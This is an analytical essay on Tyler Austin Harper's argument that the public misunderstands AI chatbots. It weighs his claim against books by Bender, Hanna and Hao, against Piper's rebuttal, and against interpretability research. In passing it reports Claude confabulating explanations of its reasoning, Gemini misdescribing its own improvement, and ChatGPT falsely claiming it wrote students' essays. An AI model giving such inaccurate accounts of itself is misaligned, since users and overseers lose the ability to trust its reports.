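# Tyler Austin Harper on public misunderstanding of AI, and the AI Con critique

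## Harper's essay and the two books behind it

On 6 June 2025, *The Atlantic* published *What happens when people don't understand how AI works*, an essay by the American writer Tyler Austin Harper. Harper argued that most people misunderstand what AI chatbots are, that the companies behind them encourage this misunderstanding, and that it exposes some users to harm. He drew on two new books, *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna and *Empire of AI* by Karen Hao. He was still promoting the essay in 2026, when The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* attacked it as misinformation.

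Harper's subject is AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems are, how they work and where they fail. The systems he discusses are large language models, which are neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text piece by piece. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use these models to converse with people. Harper thinks the technology industry has a tradition of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human.

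Bates College (2020) introduced Harper as a new assistant professor of environmental studies with a doctorate in comparative literature from New York University. His academic book project, according to the Federalist Society, concerns ideas of human extinction before the nuclear age. MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Hires Three Staff Writers* reports his move from Bates to the magazine's staff; his earlier pieces for it had ranged from gun ownership to ChatGPT on college campuses. His literary training shows in the essay's moral vocabulary and in its opening, which quotes the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's warning that "the machines are gaining ground upon us". He uses stronger moral language in Harper (2026), *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI*, where the word is "sin". He relies on other people's work for the technical question of what a language model does.

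### The argument in five steps

Harper did not number his claims, but they fall into an order.

1. Large language models do not understand anything. Harper's wording, which Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* reproduces at length, is that they "do not, cannot, and will not". He calls them "impressive probability gadgets" that write by making "statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next. This is a claim of fact, although its truth depends on what one means by "understand". The "cannot" and "will not" also go well beyond anything that observing the models of 2025 could establish.

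2. The industry describes the models as minds. This too is a claim of fact, and Harper supports it with remarks by three chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI praised the "emotional intelligence" of ChatGPT-4.5 and said that users felt they were "talking to a thoughtful person". Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described the goal of building models "able to understand the world around us". These are uneven as evidence. Amodei was forecasting and Hassabis was stating an aim; only Altman credited a mental quality to a product people could already use.

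3. The public believes the description. In Harper's words people "fail to grasp how large language models work", and miss that the models only "mimic and mirror" thought and feeling. A survey could test this claim of fact, but the survey Harper cites measured something else. The Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of AI experts, and only 17 percent of American adults, thought AI would make the United States better. Harper reads the gap as healthy distrust. A person can distrust a machine and still imagine a mind in it, so the figures leave the question of belief open.

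4. Some people enter damaging relationships with chatbots. Here fact and moral judgement mix. Harper describes cases of chatbot-related delusion, a false, fixed belief that forms or grows in conversation with a chatbot: users decided that the program was a divine guide, or that they themselves were sages. Whether such cases occur, and how often, is a matter of fact. But Harper also objects to AI therapists, AI dating and the AI friends that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has promised, and part of that objection is ethical. Friendship, he argues, takes reciprocity and negotiation with another human being, and a "personalised" friend misses the point of having one. A perfectly contented user would not count against this view.

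5. Knowledge would spare people the worst. This is a prediction about cause and effect, and Harper states it mildly: people who know what the models are "may be spared" the worst consequences. The knowledge he has in mind is broader than it first looks, though. It includes knowing which "work, interactions, and parts of life" the models should replace and which they should not. No engineer can supply that part, because it is a set of values.

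Harper's moral objection does not depend on the claim that chatbots lack understanding. Even if a chatbot did understand its user, he could still argue that it made a poor friend, since the user would never have to give anything back. His account of delusion is easier to challenge because it assumes that false belief is a cause of the harm and that a person becoming delusional could take in and use correct information.

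### What Harper means by a con

Harper argues that AI is not what its developers sell it as, "a new class of thinking — and, soon, feeling — machines". He allows that the technology may be remarkable and useful, and that it may transform the world, perhaps for the better, "in the right hands". Slashdot's summary omitted this concession and announced that *The Atlantic* was calling the foundation of the AI industry a scam. A reader restored the missing sentence in the comments. Harper's claim about the scam was also less blunt than the summary implied. Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent* quotes him as writing that the two books "suggest" this.

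The same Slashdot reader raised the serious objection that if the con amounts to overblown marketing, every industry runs one, and the essay's claim is commonplace. Harper has to answer that this exaggeration does unusual damage because it concerns whether there is someone on the other side of the conversation. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the charge of a con depend on the evidence of harm.

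Harper refers to "Silicon Valley con artistry", which implies deliberate deception. Hao, who has studied Altman more closely than most, will not go that far. When Scientific American asked her in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* whether Altman had lied about OpenAI's abilities or come to believe his own marketing, she replied that it was really hard to work out whether he was a believer or had found other people's beliefs politically useful.

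### The two books

*The AI Con* (2025) is by Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *Beyond the Hype*, they explain that the book is about the hype around AI, whose interests that hype serves, and the harm done in its name. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job*, they argue that chatbots rest on a "parlor trick", which works because people who read fluent text imagine a mind behind it.

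*Empire of AI* (2025) is a work of reporting by Hao, who has covered AI since 2018. By the book's own count, reported in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, it draws on more than 300 interviews with around 260 people. Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, says these people include over 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, and also mentions company memos and Slack messages as sources. OpenAI had refused to speak to Hao for three years after she profiled it for *MIT Technology Review*, and it withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters for the book.

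Hao describes OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, founded in 2015 to benefit all of humanity, that staked everything on building larger models. Its researchers relied on what they called scaling laws, which hold that a model's performance improves predictably with more training data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable values inside the network). The office joke was that the secret of the company's success, the word "scale", would fit on a grain of rice. If the laws hold, whoever can gather the most text, chips, electricity and water wins. According to Hao, OpenAI gathered these resources and stopped publishing much of how it built its models, citing safety.

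Hao takes her title from a comparison between the AI industry and European empires. In a passage of the book that the Whiting Foundation reprints, she writes that the empires took resources that were not their own and exploited the labour of the people they subjugated. They justified this by their supposed superiority and modernity, and by the need to keep up with rival empires. She sees parallels in the AI industry's use of text scraped from the internet, land and water for data centres, and low-paid contract workers, and in its promise of a better future for everyone and its race against competitors. Hao also sees a religious element in the quest for artificial general intelligence, a machine that would match human abilities across the board, and calls it "a faith-based idea".

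The comparison is weakest on the use of force. The Kenyan workers in the book applied for their jobs, and Daniel Pena, a scholar in Montevideo, won a lawsuit forcing Uruguay's environment ministry to disclose the water terms of a proposed Google data centre. The comparison is much stronger as a description of who bears the burdens and who keeps the money, which the book supports mainly with its reporting on Kenya. Deck finds the argument compelling but concedes that Hao often leaves it aside to return to intrigue in San Francisco.

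### The workers in Nairobi

OpenAI's models had learned from the whole internet and readily produced violent, racist and sexual text, a problem the company had to address before it could sell a chatbot to the public. Its solution was a second AI system that would catch such text before a user saw it. To train this filter, OpenAI needed examples that people had labeled.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Nairobi. Some came from the worst parts of the internet, and OpenAI's own models generated others. Workers were split into teams for sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, and they read each passage and assigned it to a category. Perrigo (2023) broke the story in *TIME* with *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, which drew on payslips, contracts and interviews with four employees. Hao then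 did her own reporting in Kenya, which she described that July in The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), and she returned to the episode in the book. The accounts describe the same work but give different numbers.

| Account | Pay | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, from documents and workers | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift |
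| Sama's statement to Perrigo | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax | 70 passages per nine-hour shift |
| The Wall Street Journal | about $1.50 to $3.75 an hour | sometimes hundreds of passages a day |
| Hao's book, according to Deck | under $13 a day | 15,000 items a month |

Thirteen dollars for a nine-hour shift is about $1.44 an hour, which matches what Perrigo found a junior labeller could earn by exceeding every target. The workload figures are harder to reconcile, because 15,000 items a month is nearly 700 per working day, far more than the other figures. Text length may explain some of the difference, since the early texts were at most two sentences long and later ones ran to five or six paragraphs. The work was not well paid by any of these figures, given that the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

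OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said it set wages by a recognised living-wage formula and that the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had not known how small a share reached the workers.

The book's central figure here is Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the sexual content team and read descriptions of child abuse day after day. He had recently married and doted on his wife's young daughter. He told Hao that the texts came back to him when he looked at the girl, and that he withdrew from her and from his wife. Sama offered counselling, but he recalled sessions that opened with "How was your day?" and went little deeper. One evening he came home with the fish his wife had asked for and found that she and the child had gone. Okinyi said he was proud of having helped to make ChatGPT safe, but he also wondered whether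 what he gave was worth what he got in return.

Sama ended the contracts in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It told *TIME* that OpenAI had begun to ask for images in illegal categories; OpenAI called that a miscommunication. The workers were freed from the material, but most moved to lower-paid tasks and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling management that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Defenders of such outsourcing can cite that remark with some justice, since it shows that the job was better than the alternatives on offer. It does not settle whether a client paying $12.50 an hour should have made sure that the workers got proper care.

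Hao also describes labour that didn't involve disturbing material. Tens of thousands of people teach chatbots what a good answer looks like. One of them, a Kenyan woman named Winnie, found tasks through the platform Remotasks. She waited months for work to appear, and when it did, she worked up to 22 hours straight to feed her children.

### Water, and a correction

Hao's chapters on natural resources follow activists in Chile and Uruguay who fought proposed data centres in places short of drinking water. In December 2025, Hao (2025) corrected a striking figure in those chapters about a planned Google site in Cerrillos, Chile. The original put the site's water use at "more than one thousand times" that of the entire population, as quoted by WIRED (2025), but the corrected figure is only slightly more than the population's use. The error arose because a government document had printed litres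 where it meant cubic metres.

### Where Hao parts from Bender and Hanna

Harper presents the books as allies, and they partly are. The Next Big Idea Club's introduction to Bender and Hanna's summary of *The AI Con* lists cutting labour costs and concentrating power among the industry's goals. Hao's early chapters recount the dispute over a 2021 paper by Bender and co-authors that called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability, without meaning. But Hao mostly reports on power and labour, while Bender and Hanna argue about what the technology is, and either side could be right even if the other were wrong. Okinyi's wages would be just as poor if language models understood every word, and better pay from OpenAI would not have made the models understand anything.

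Hao also sees value in the technology. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* reports her view that AI itself is not the problem and cites her example of a small New Zealand project that uses AI to revive the Māori language. She is enthusiastic about AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and wants more specialised models like it, along with fair wages and tighter disclosure rules. She also favours educating the public, which Harper considers the main remedy.

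Bender and Hanna support Harper's opening claim that the models understand nothing. Hao gives him a reason to distrust the companies selling them, and an account of how their product harms other people. She is more cautious than he is about intelligence. She told *Scientific American* that there is no scientific consensus on what intelligence is, and she uses this point to challenge companies' promises of a humanlike machine soon. The lack of consensus is an equal problem for a critic who says that a machine "cannot" understand.

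## What language models do, and whether they understand

Harper makes his technical case against chatbots in one sentence, saying that they write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. The second half describes a real procedure, next-token prediction. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token at random, favouring the probable ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

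### From scores to words

The network first computes a score for every token. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, and raising a token's score by one point multiplies its probability relative to any other token by about 2.7.

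Suppose the prompt is "who was the president in 1880" and only three tokens could follow it. The scores below are invented, and the formula converts them to probabilities.

| Next token | Score after first stage | Probability | Score after post-training | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.04 |
| ? | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Rutherford | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.84 |

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict existing text, a process that Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The model receives a passage with the last word missing and outputs its probabilities for that word. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the true word more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the true word's probability. In the example "who was the president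 in 1880", the penalty is 0.41 if the next word is "and" and 2.41 if it is "Rutherford". The model gives "and" a higher probability at this stage because, in ordinary prose, such a phrase mostly appears in the middle of a sentence about somebody.

Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Workers compare several responses to the same prompt and choose the best, and developers use those choices to train the model further. People who ask about 1880 want to hear about Rutherford B. Hayes, so this training raises the score of "Rutherford."

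Post-training changes the model's parameters but not the formula or the word-by-word loop. The new parameters change the scores and what a probability represents. The 0.67 estimated how often human writers continue that phrase with "and". The 0.84 no longer estimates any such frequency, because it also reflects what raters rewarded. Harper's phrase about which word is "likely to follow" another therefore describes a first-stage model well but ChatGPT rather poorly.

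### The octopus

This procedure doesn't settle how the model arrives at its scores, so "not by thinking" needs a separate argument. The most influential one predates ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each link an expression e to a communicative intent i that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means retrieving i given e. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened, and a collection of text contains the expressions but not the intents.

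Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that, and A is satisfied only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks, and A begs for advice on making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's question.

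The story presents a view of what meaning is and a prediction of where text-trained systems would fail. The prediction has held up poorly, since any current chatbot gives usable advice about bears. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on this school's arguments, recalls that the 2020 paper also described completing the sentence "Three plus five equals" as beyond "any pure LM".

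The word "pure" matters because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they say their argument does not cover systems whose training data contains more than form. For example, they argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, could not run a program because it has never seen what code does. They concede that the site also holds unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise these would have partial access to meaning. Today's chatbots have learned from human judgments of their answers, and many also take in images. The "in principle" argument therefore does not apply to them as it stands, and by saying "cannot", Harper claims more than Bender and Koller tried to prove.

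They also wrote that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if models trained only on separate bodies of text in two languages learned to translate as well as other systems. In that case, they suggested concluding that accurate translation does not require understanding after all, which means they are treating their thesis as a definition that this result could not disprove.

### The parrot

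Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of their paper is about the risks of ever larger models: the energy they use, internet text that overrepresents dominant viewpoints, and datasets too big for anyone to document. They asked researchers to weigh the environmental harm and financial cost before building such models. On understanding, they repeated the earlier thesis that language models succeed only at tasks that can be done by "manipulating linguistic form".

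"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" added the image of the parrot, a machine "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", and a warning that people take fluent text as the expression of somebody's intent, even when nobody is accountable for it. A made this mistake with the octopus, and Bender and her co-authors feared that the public would make it too.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* identifies at least seven separate claims made under the "stochastic parrot" slogan. The crudest is that a language model is a Markov chain, in effect a large table of how often one string follows another. This is false, because the networks build internal representations that work on text that was not in their training data. A commenter there fairly objects that Bender and her colleagues never said this. They said that models predict tokens from context, which was true of the models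 they were writing about. Another claim is that reasoning requires someone who can be held responsible for what they say. No advance in engineering could refute that, because it concerns the standing people grant a speaker.

### Piper's reply

The journalist Kelsey Piper attacked Harper by name in The Argument in 2026. She installed a copy of GPT-2 that had completed only the first stage of training and asked it who was president in 1880. The model continued her question as if it were an unfinished sentence, adding "and the first president ever to resign under fire". When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, the model treated the instruction as more text to continue and invented correspondence about a Mrs Taylor. A current chatbot answers the question in verse. Piper concluded that next-token prediction is only the first step in building such a system, and that almost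 all the intelligent behaviour comes from later steps.

Piper's demonstration changes two things at once, because GPT-2 lacks post-training and is also tiny and old. She admits that it is "a very weak text predictor". A modern model without post-training would know far more about Hayes, even if it were just as prone to ramble. One of her readers made a related objection in the comments, writing that models at every stage are next-token predictors. Post-training shifts the distribution of predictions, the reader argued, but almost all the information in the model is there beforehand.

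The toy example shows that the reader is right about the procedure, but Piper is right that knowing the procedure doesn't let us predict much about what a finished system will do. She also points out that a chatbot can produce wildly improbable text on request, which seems odd for a machine that only picks likely words. That point is weaker than it seems, because strange text is the likely continuation once the request is part of the prompt. Still, the model has to take account of the request to produce that text, and "guessing the next word" doesn't explain how it does so.

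Piper also argues from her own use of these systems. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, found and installed GPT-2 on her laptop within five minutes of a casually worded request. In another window, it was rewriting parts of a video game for her, adding about three dozen minor characters and fixing dialogue she disliked. When the game crashed, she told Claude there was a screenshot on her desktop, and it found the image, read the error message and fixed the fault while she got on with her job. The sceptical reader had a worse experience with the same company's model. When asked for a major feature, it left subtle bugs that took so long to trace that the time lost roughly equalled the time saved. Two anecdotes can't establish how reliable these systems are, but Piper's shows that they can carry out some long tasks that involve noticing and correcting errors.

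She accuses Harper of "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for climate claims that are seldom strictly false but reliably mislead. She adds that some of Harper's statements are simply wrong. The misinformation charge is fair when applied to Harper's sentence about guesses, because a reader who learns only that chatbots guess the next word will expect them to be bad at things they are good at.

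Others accept the facts about the models' performance but still call them parrots. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, from February 2026, grants that newer training methods have greatly improved the models and that millions of people find them useful. It argues that they are still parrots because their input and output are language, with no conscious creature in between. This position is consistent, but it no longer predicts what the models will be unable to do.

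### The training goal and the result

Scott Alexander thought Piper described post-training well, but he answered her critics differently. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that they confuse the goal that shaped a system with the computation the system performs. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving an equation is still thinking about the equation, and a monk can choose celibacy. Similarly, training rewarded the model for predicting tokens, and its internal computation is whatever turned out to predict them well.

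He then offers a closer parallel from neuroscience. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its mistakes. If so, people are next-token predictors of a kind. Altman made the point more flippantly in a 2022 tweet, saying that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender rejects the comparison. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse each other's phrases, but they do so because the phrases are meaningful to them and they intend to communicate something.

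Alexander's evolutionary analogy does not depend on the neuroscience. It shows that being trained to predict words does not rule out thinking. But it gives no reason to believe that a model does think, since a simple training goal can also produce a simple mechanism. Deciding whether a model thinks requires evidence about that particular model, and on this point the dispute conflates what a model can output, what happens inside it, and whether either should be called "understanding".

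### What comes out

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The model could not have copied the answer from its training text, because nobody had found it before.

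This is hard to reconcile with the position Bender still holds. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, which does not mention Piper, Bender (2026) suggests that people testing the systems may be mistakenly reading "reasoning" into a stream of likely next words. That can happen in conversation, where a generous listener supplies missing meaning, as A did for the octopus. But nine mathematicians looking for an error in a proof do not supply what is missing, and the proof is valid whatever they believe about its author.

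Mitchell describes a different weakness, which she calls "jagged intelligence". A person who can do research mathematics can also do school arithmetic, but this isn't reliably true of language models. Mitchell cites Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't matter. Every model they tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the originals. She also warns that models may have seen test questions during training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

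Those experiments used models that have since been surpassed, so they are poor evidence of what a late-2026 system will get wrong. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who is not an AI sceptic, supports Mitchell's more general claim that odd and unpredictable failures have persisted as the systems improved. He said in 2025 that the models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

Harper wrote that the models are not smart "in any meaningful or recognizably human sense of the word". The Erdős result refutes that, because it settled a question that mathematicians had left open for eighty years, and anyone would call a person who did that smart. Mitchell's evidence supports a narrower claim, that the models' abilities are distributed very differently from ours.

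### What happens inside

Researchers can also examine the network while it writes. *The Cathedral and the Stones* describes a study that Anthropic published in March 2025 of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a rhyming poem, the model identified candidate rhyme words before starting the line that would end in one, then wrote the line to reach the rhyme. It still produced one token at a time, but its choice of each token depended on a rhyme word several words ahead.

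Maar and colleagues tested this in a 2026 conference paper that the same essay reports. At the end of one line, they inserted a pattern of activity representing a particular rhyme into the network, and the words leading up to the rhyme in the next line changed to suit it. They found such planning in several families of models, including some models with only a billion parameters. Their work partly addresses a commenter's complaint that nearly all the essay's evidence came from Anthropic, a company with a financial interest in the conclusion.

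Alexander describes another case, in which Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model must track how many characters the line already holds and compare that with the usual width. A separate internal feature for every possible count would be wasteful, and a single feature that rose with the count would be too imprecise. Claude instead represents each quantity along a spiral curve in six dimensions and compares the two by rotating one curve against the other. This method of measuring lines emerged from training for next-token prediction, without anyone designing it.

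A common reply is that there is no mystery to investigate. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* points to the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who wrote a working language model in 200 lines of code, and asks at which step of enlarging it "understanding" could get in. But the code contains only the procedure for training and running a model. A large model stores what it has learned in billions of parameters that no programmer wrote, and researchers found the rhyme planning and the spirals there. The article makes a better point about learning when it notes that a child can learn what a cat is from a handful of cats, while a machine needs a vast number of pictures. The two processes must differ, but it doesn't follow that only one of them can amount to thought.

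In the same research, Claude's written account of its reasoning sometimes matched the computation that the researchers traced, and sometimes Claude made up a plausible account afterwards. A chatbot's explanation of its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

Harper's "not by thinking" is false of these models if "thinking" means working towards a goal through intermediate steps. If he means conscious thought, neither the experiments nor his remarks about word-guessing are evidence for or against his claim.

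### What "understand" means

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intent behind it. Piper told Claude that her game had crashed when she left the caves and that a screenshot was on the desktop. She did not ask for anything, but Claude found the screenshot, worked out what had broken and fixed it, which was what she wanted. By Bender and Koller's own definition, Claude understood her.

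Anyone who denies this has to require something more for understanding, and there are serious candidates. Bender also requires the speaker to have intentions. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. Mitchell stresses that people have bodies, explore the world out of curiosity and care about the consequences of what they do. These are real differences between people and chatbots, but whether understanding requires these human traits is a decision about how to use the word, which more impressive chatbot output will not settle.

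Harper's claim that language models "do not" understand is true on some respectable definitions of understanding and false on others, including the one in the paper that made the argument famous. His claim that they "cannot" understand depends on choosing a definition that rules machines out in advance, and his claim that they "will not" is a prediction for which he has no separate evidence.

He has a stronger case when he denies that the models have feelings, since neither Piper nor Alexander offers evidence that they do. The closest evidence in this literature is an Anthropic study from October 2025, also reported in *The Cathedral and the Stones*, in which Claude models could sometimes, but not reliably, identify a concept that researchers had planted in their internal activity. Detecting a planted concept is very different from being sad or fond of someone.

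## How AI is sold, and why people see a mind in it

Companies can sell a chatbot as having a mind whether or not it has one. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna think this starts with the name "AI", which they call "a marketing term" that people use when they stand to profit from making a technology seem human. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic, but companies don't sell them as AI.

Bender and Hanna prefer to speak of automation and to ask what a particular system automates. They count five kinds:

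- decisions, such as who gets bail, a loan or a welfare payment
- classification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a driving licence
- recommendation, such as the order of posts in a social media feed
- transcription and translation
- the generation of text and images, which is what ChatGPT does

They worry that someone charmed by a chatbot will assume the same "intelligence" runs the software that decides benefit claims. Bender repeats the argument in her 2026 encyclopedia article, insisting that the things people call AI are separate, purpose-built systems. That is true of the bail software but much less true of chatbots. A single model handled prose, a screenshot and code for Kelsey Piper. People are right to think of a chatbot as one flexible system, but they can't infer from this how a court sets bail.

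The label's history supports Bender and Hanna better. The mathematician John McCarthy coined it in the 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He wanted a name that would unite a varied set of problems and distinguish his group from a rival field, cybernetics. In Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, Hao says McCarthy coined it "largely as a marketing ploy". When funding later dried up, companies selling translation and speech software avoided the term, then took it up again in the 2010s when investors returned.

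### Promises and threats

Bender and Hanna define hype as the inflation of something you must buy or invest in early to avoid missing out. AI hype also ties the product to an old fantasy of sentient machines. Before OpenAI demonstrated a voice assistant, Altman tweeted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system.

Bender and Hanna count frightening predictions as hype too. Their book opens in late 2023 at a US Senate forum, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked attendees for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all. The answers ran from 0 to 90 percent. They think these numbers have no basis in data, and that such talk makes AI's builders look almost godlike while drawing attention away from people automation is already hurting. One of those people is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters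 because a face-matching program mistook him for a thief.

This theory doesn't account for everyone at the forum. Anthropic and OpenAI each had someone there, but the professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were there too, and a sales motive doesn't explain why professors worry. A prediction can also be true even if the person making it has something to sell. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, says that when executives build a technology they say might destroy the world, it looks to newcomers as if they are either "complete psychopaths" or don't believe what they say. That is a good reason to doubt the executives, but it doesn't settle whether the technology is dangerous.

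Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which still concerned them more. The public can evidently hold both worries at once, but Bender and Hanna may still be right about senators, whose time and votes are more limited.

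### ELIZA

Bender and Hanna explain that people work out what a speaker meant from the words, what they know or guess about the speaker, and what the two have in common. Readers do this by reflex, even when fluent text comes from a machine, so they imagine an author who isn't there.

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology encountered this in 1966 with ELIZA, a chatbot simple enough to follow by hand. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, matched the surrounding words to a pattern and fitted the pieces into a template. One pattern was "you", then any words, then "me". If a user typed "You hate me", ELIZA put "hate" into a stock question, "What makes you think I hate you?"

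A user reads this as a therapist gently probing a fear, but the pattern would accept any word in the middle, so "You butter me" would have produced "What makes you think I butter you?" Under another rule, the program answered the word "everybody" with "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum cast the program as a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's remarks back into questions, because such a therapist can carry on a conversation without knowing anything about the world.

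Joseph Weizenbaum recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him build the program ELIZA for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. Users' reactions shocked him, and he criticized AI for the rest of his life.

Nobody had promoted ELIZA to the secretary. Her reaction fits what Bender and Hanna say about reading, but it is a problem for Harper's explanation. *The Dangers of GenAI and AI illiteracy* quotes him blaming the public's ignorance on "the misleading ways its loudest champions describe the technology". If people imagine a mind behind a few dozen templates without any encouragement, they would still do so if chief executives described AI more honestly.

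Harper could answer that the product itself now encourages people to see a mind in it. James Gleick makes this case in his review of the book, *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*. Chatbots refer to themselves as "I", which he calls "a lie built in by the programmers". Google's Gemini told users that it would never "deliberately" share anything inaccurate and that it was working on improving, although Google's staff were doing that work. One of Piper's readers in The Argument adds that companies hide the instructions they add to a user's message, which helps the reply sound like a character speaking. Companies could make these design choices differently.

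### What the executives said

In *Empire of AI*, Hao describes a "tradition of anthropomorphizing" that began with the name of the field and continues when developers say their software "learns", "reads" or "creates". She thinks the habit helps AI companies legally. Artists and writers have sued them for training on their work, and the companies reply that a model takes inspiration from it as a person would. The blog post *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts* quotes this passage and agrees that anthropomorphism has damaged the field, but objects that extracting patterns from thousands of examples really is more like learning than like anything else. "Learning" can be useful to a company's lawyers and still be the best word available. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for the campaign group EPIC, would drop it along with "thinking" and "deciding",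 which seems a significant loss.

Harper's examples of the tradition look milder in context. Altman's post of February 2025 was a chief executive's sales pitch, but it reported an impression when it called ChatGPT-4.5 "the first model that feels like talking to a thoughtful person to me". He also warned that the model would not "crush benchmarks".

Amodei's line about a Nobel Prize winner comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes an imagined system that he thought could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His description, which Gleick quotes more fully, included proving unsolved mathematical theorems and writing "extremely good novels". AI has since produced new mathematics, such as the Erdős result, so part of what Harper presented as hype was a sound forecast.

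Amodei's forecast and Hassabis's stated aim are both about AI's capabilities. Neither is a claim that machines have feelings, but Harper's argument holds only if people believe that machines do, or at least that machines care about them.

*The AI Con* also conflates the two beliefs. Most of its cautionary tales are about misplaced trust in a tool. Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's translation software had turned his "good morning" into "attack them". A lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Neither mistake requires believing that the software has a mind. Jared Mumm, who taught at Texas A&M University, came closer to that belief when he asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, treated its yes as testimony and gave the whole class incomplete grades.

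### How many people see a mind

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100. Two thirds gave it more than the minimum score. A person who answers 5 out of 100 is mostly expressing doubt, so this result doesn't show that most people think ChatGPT is conscious, although it has been widely cited as proof that they do.

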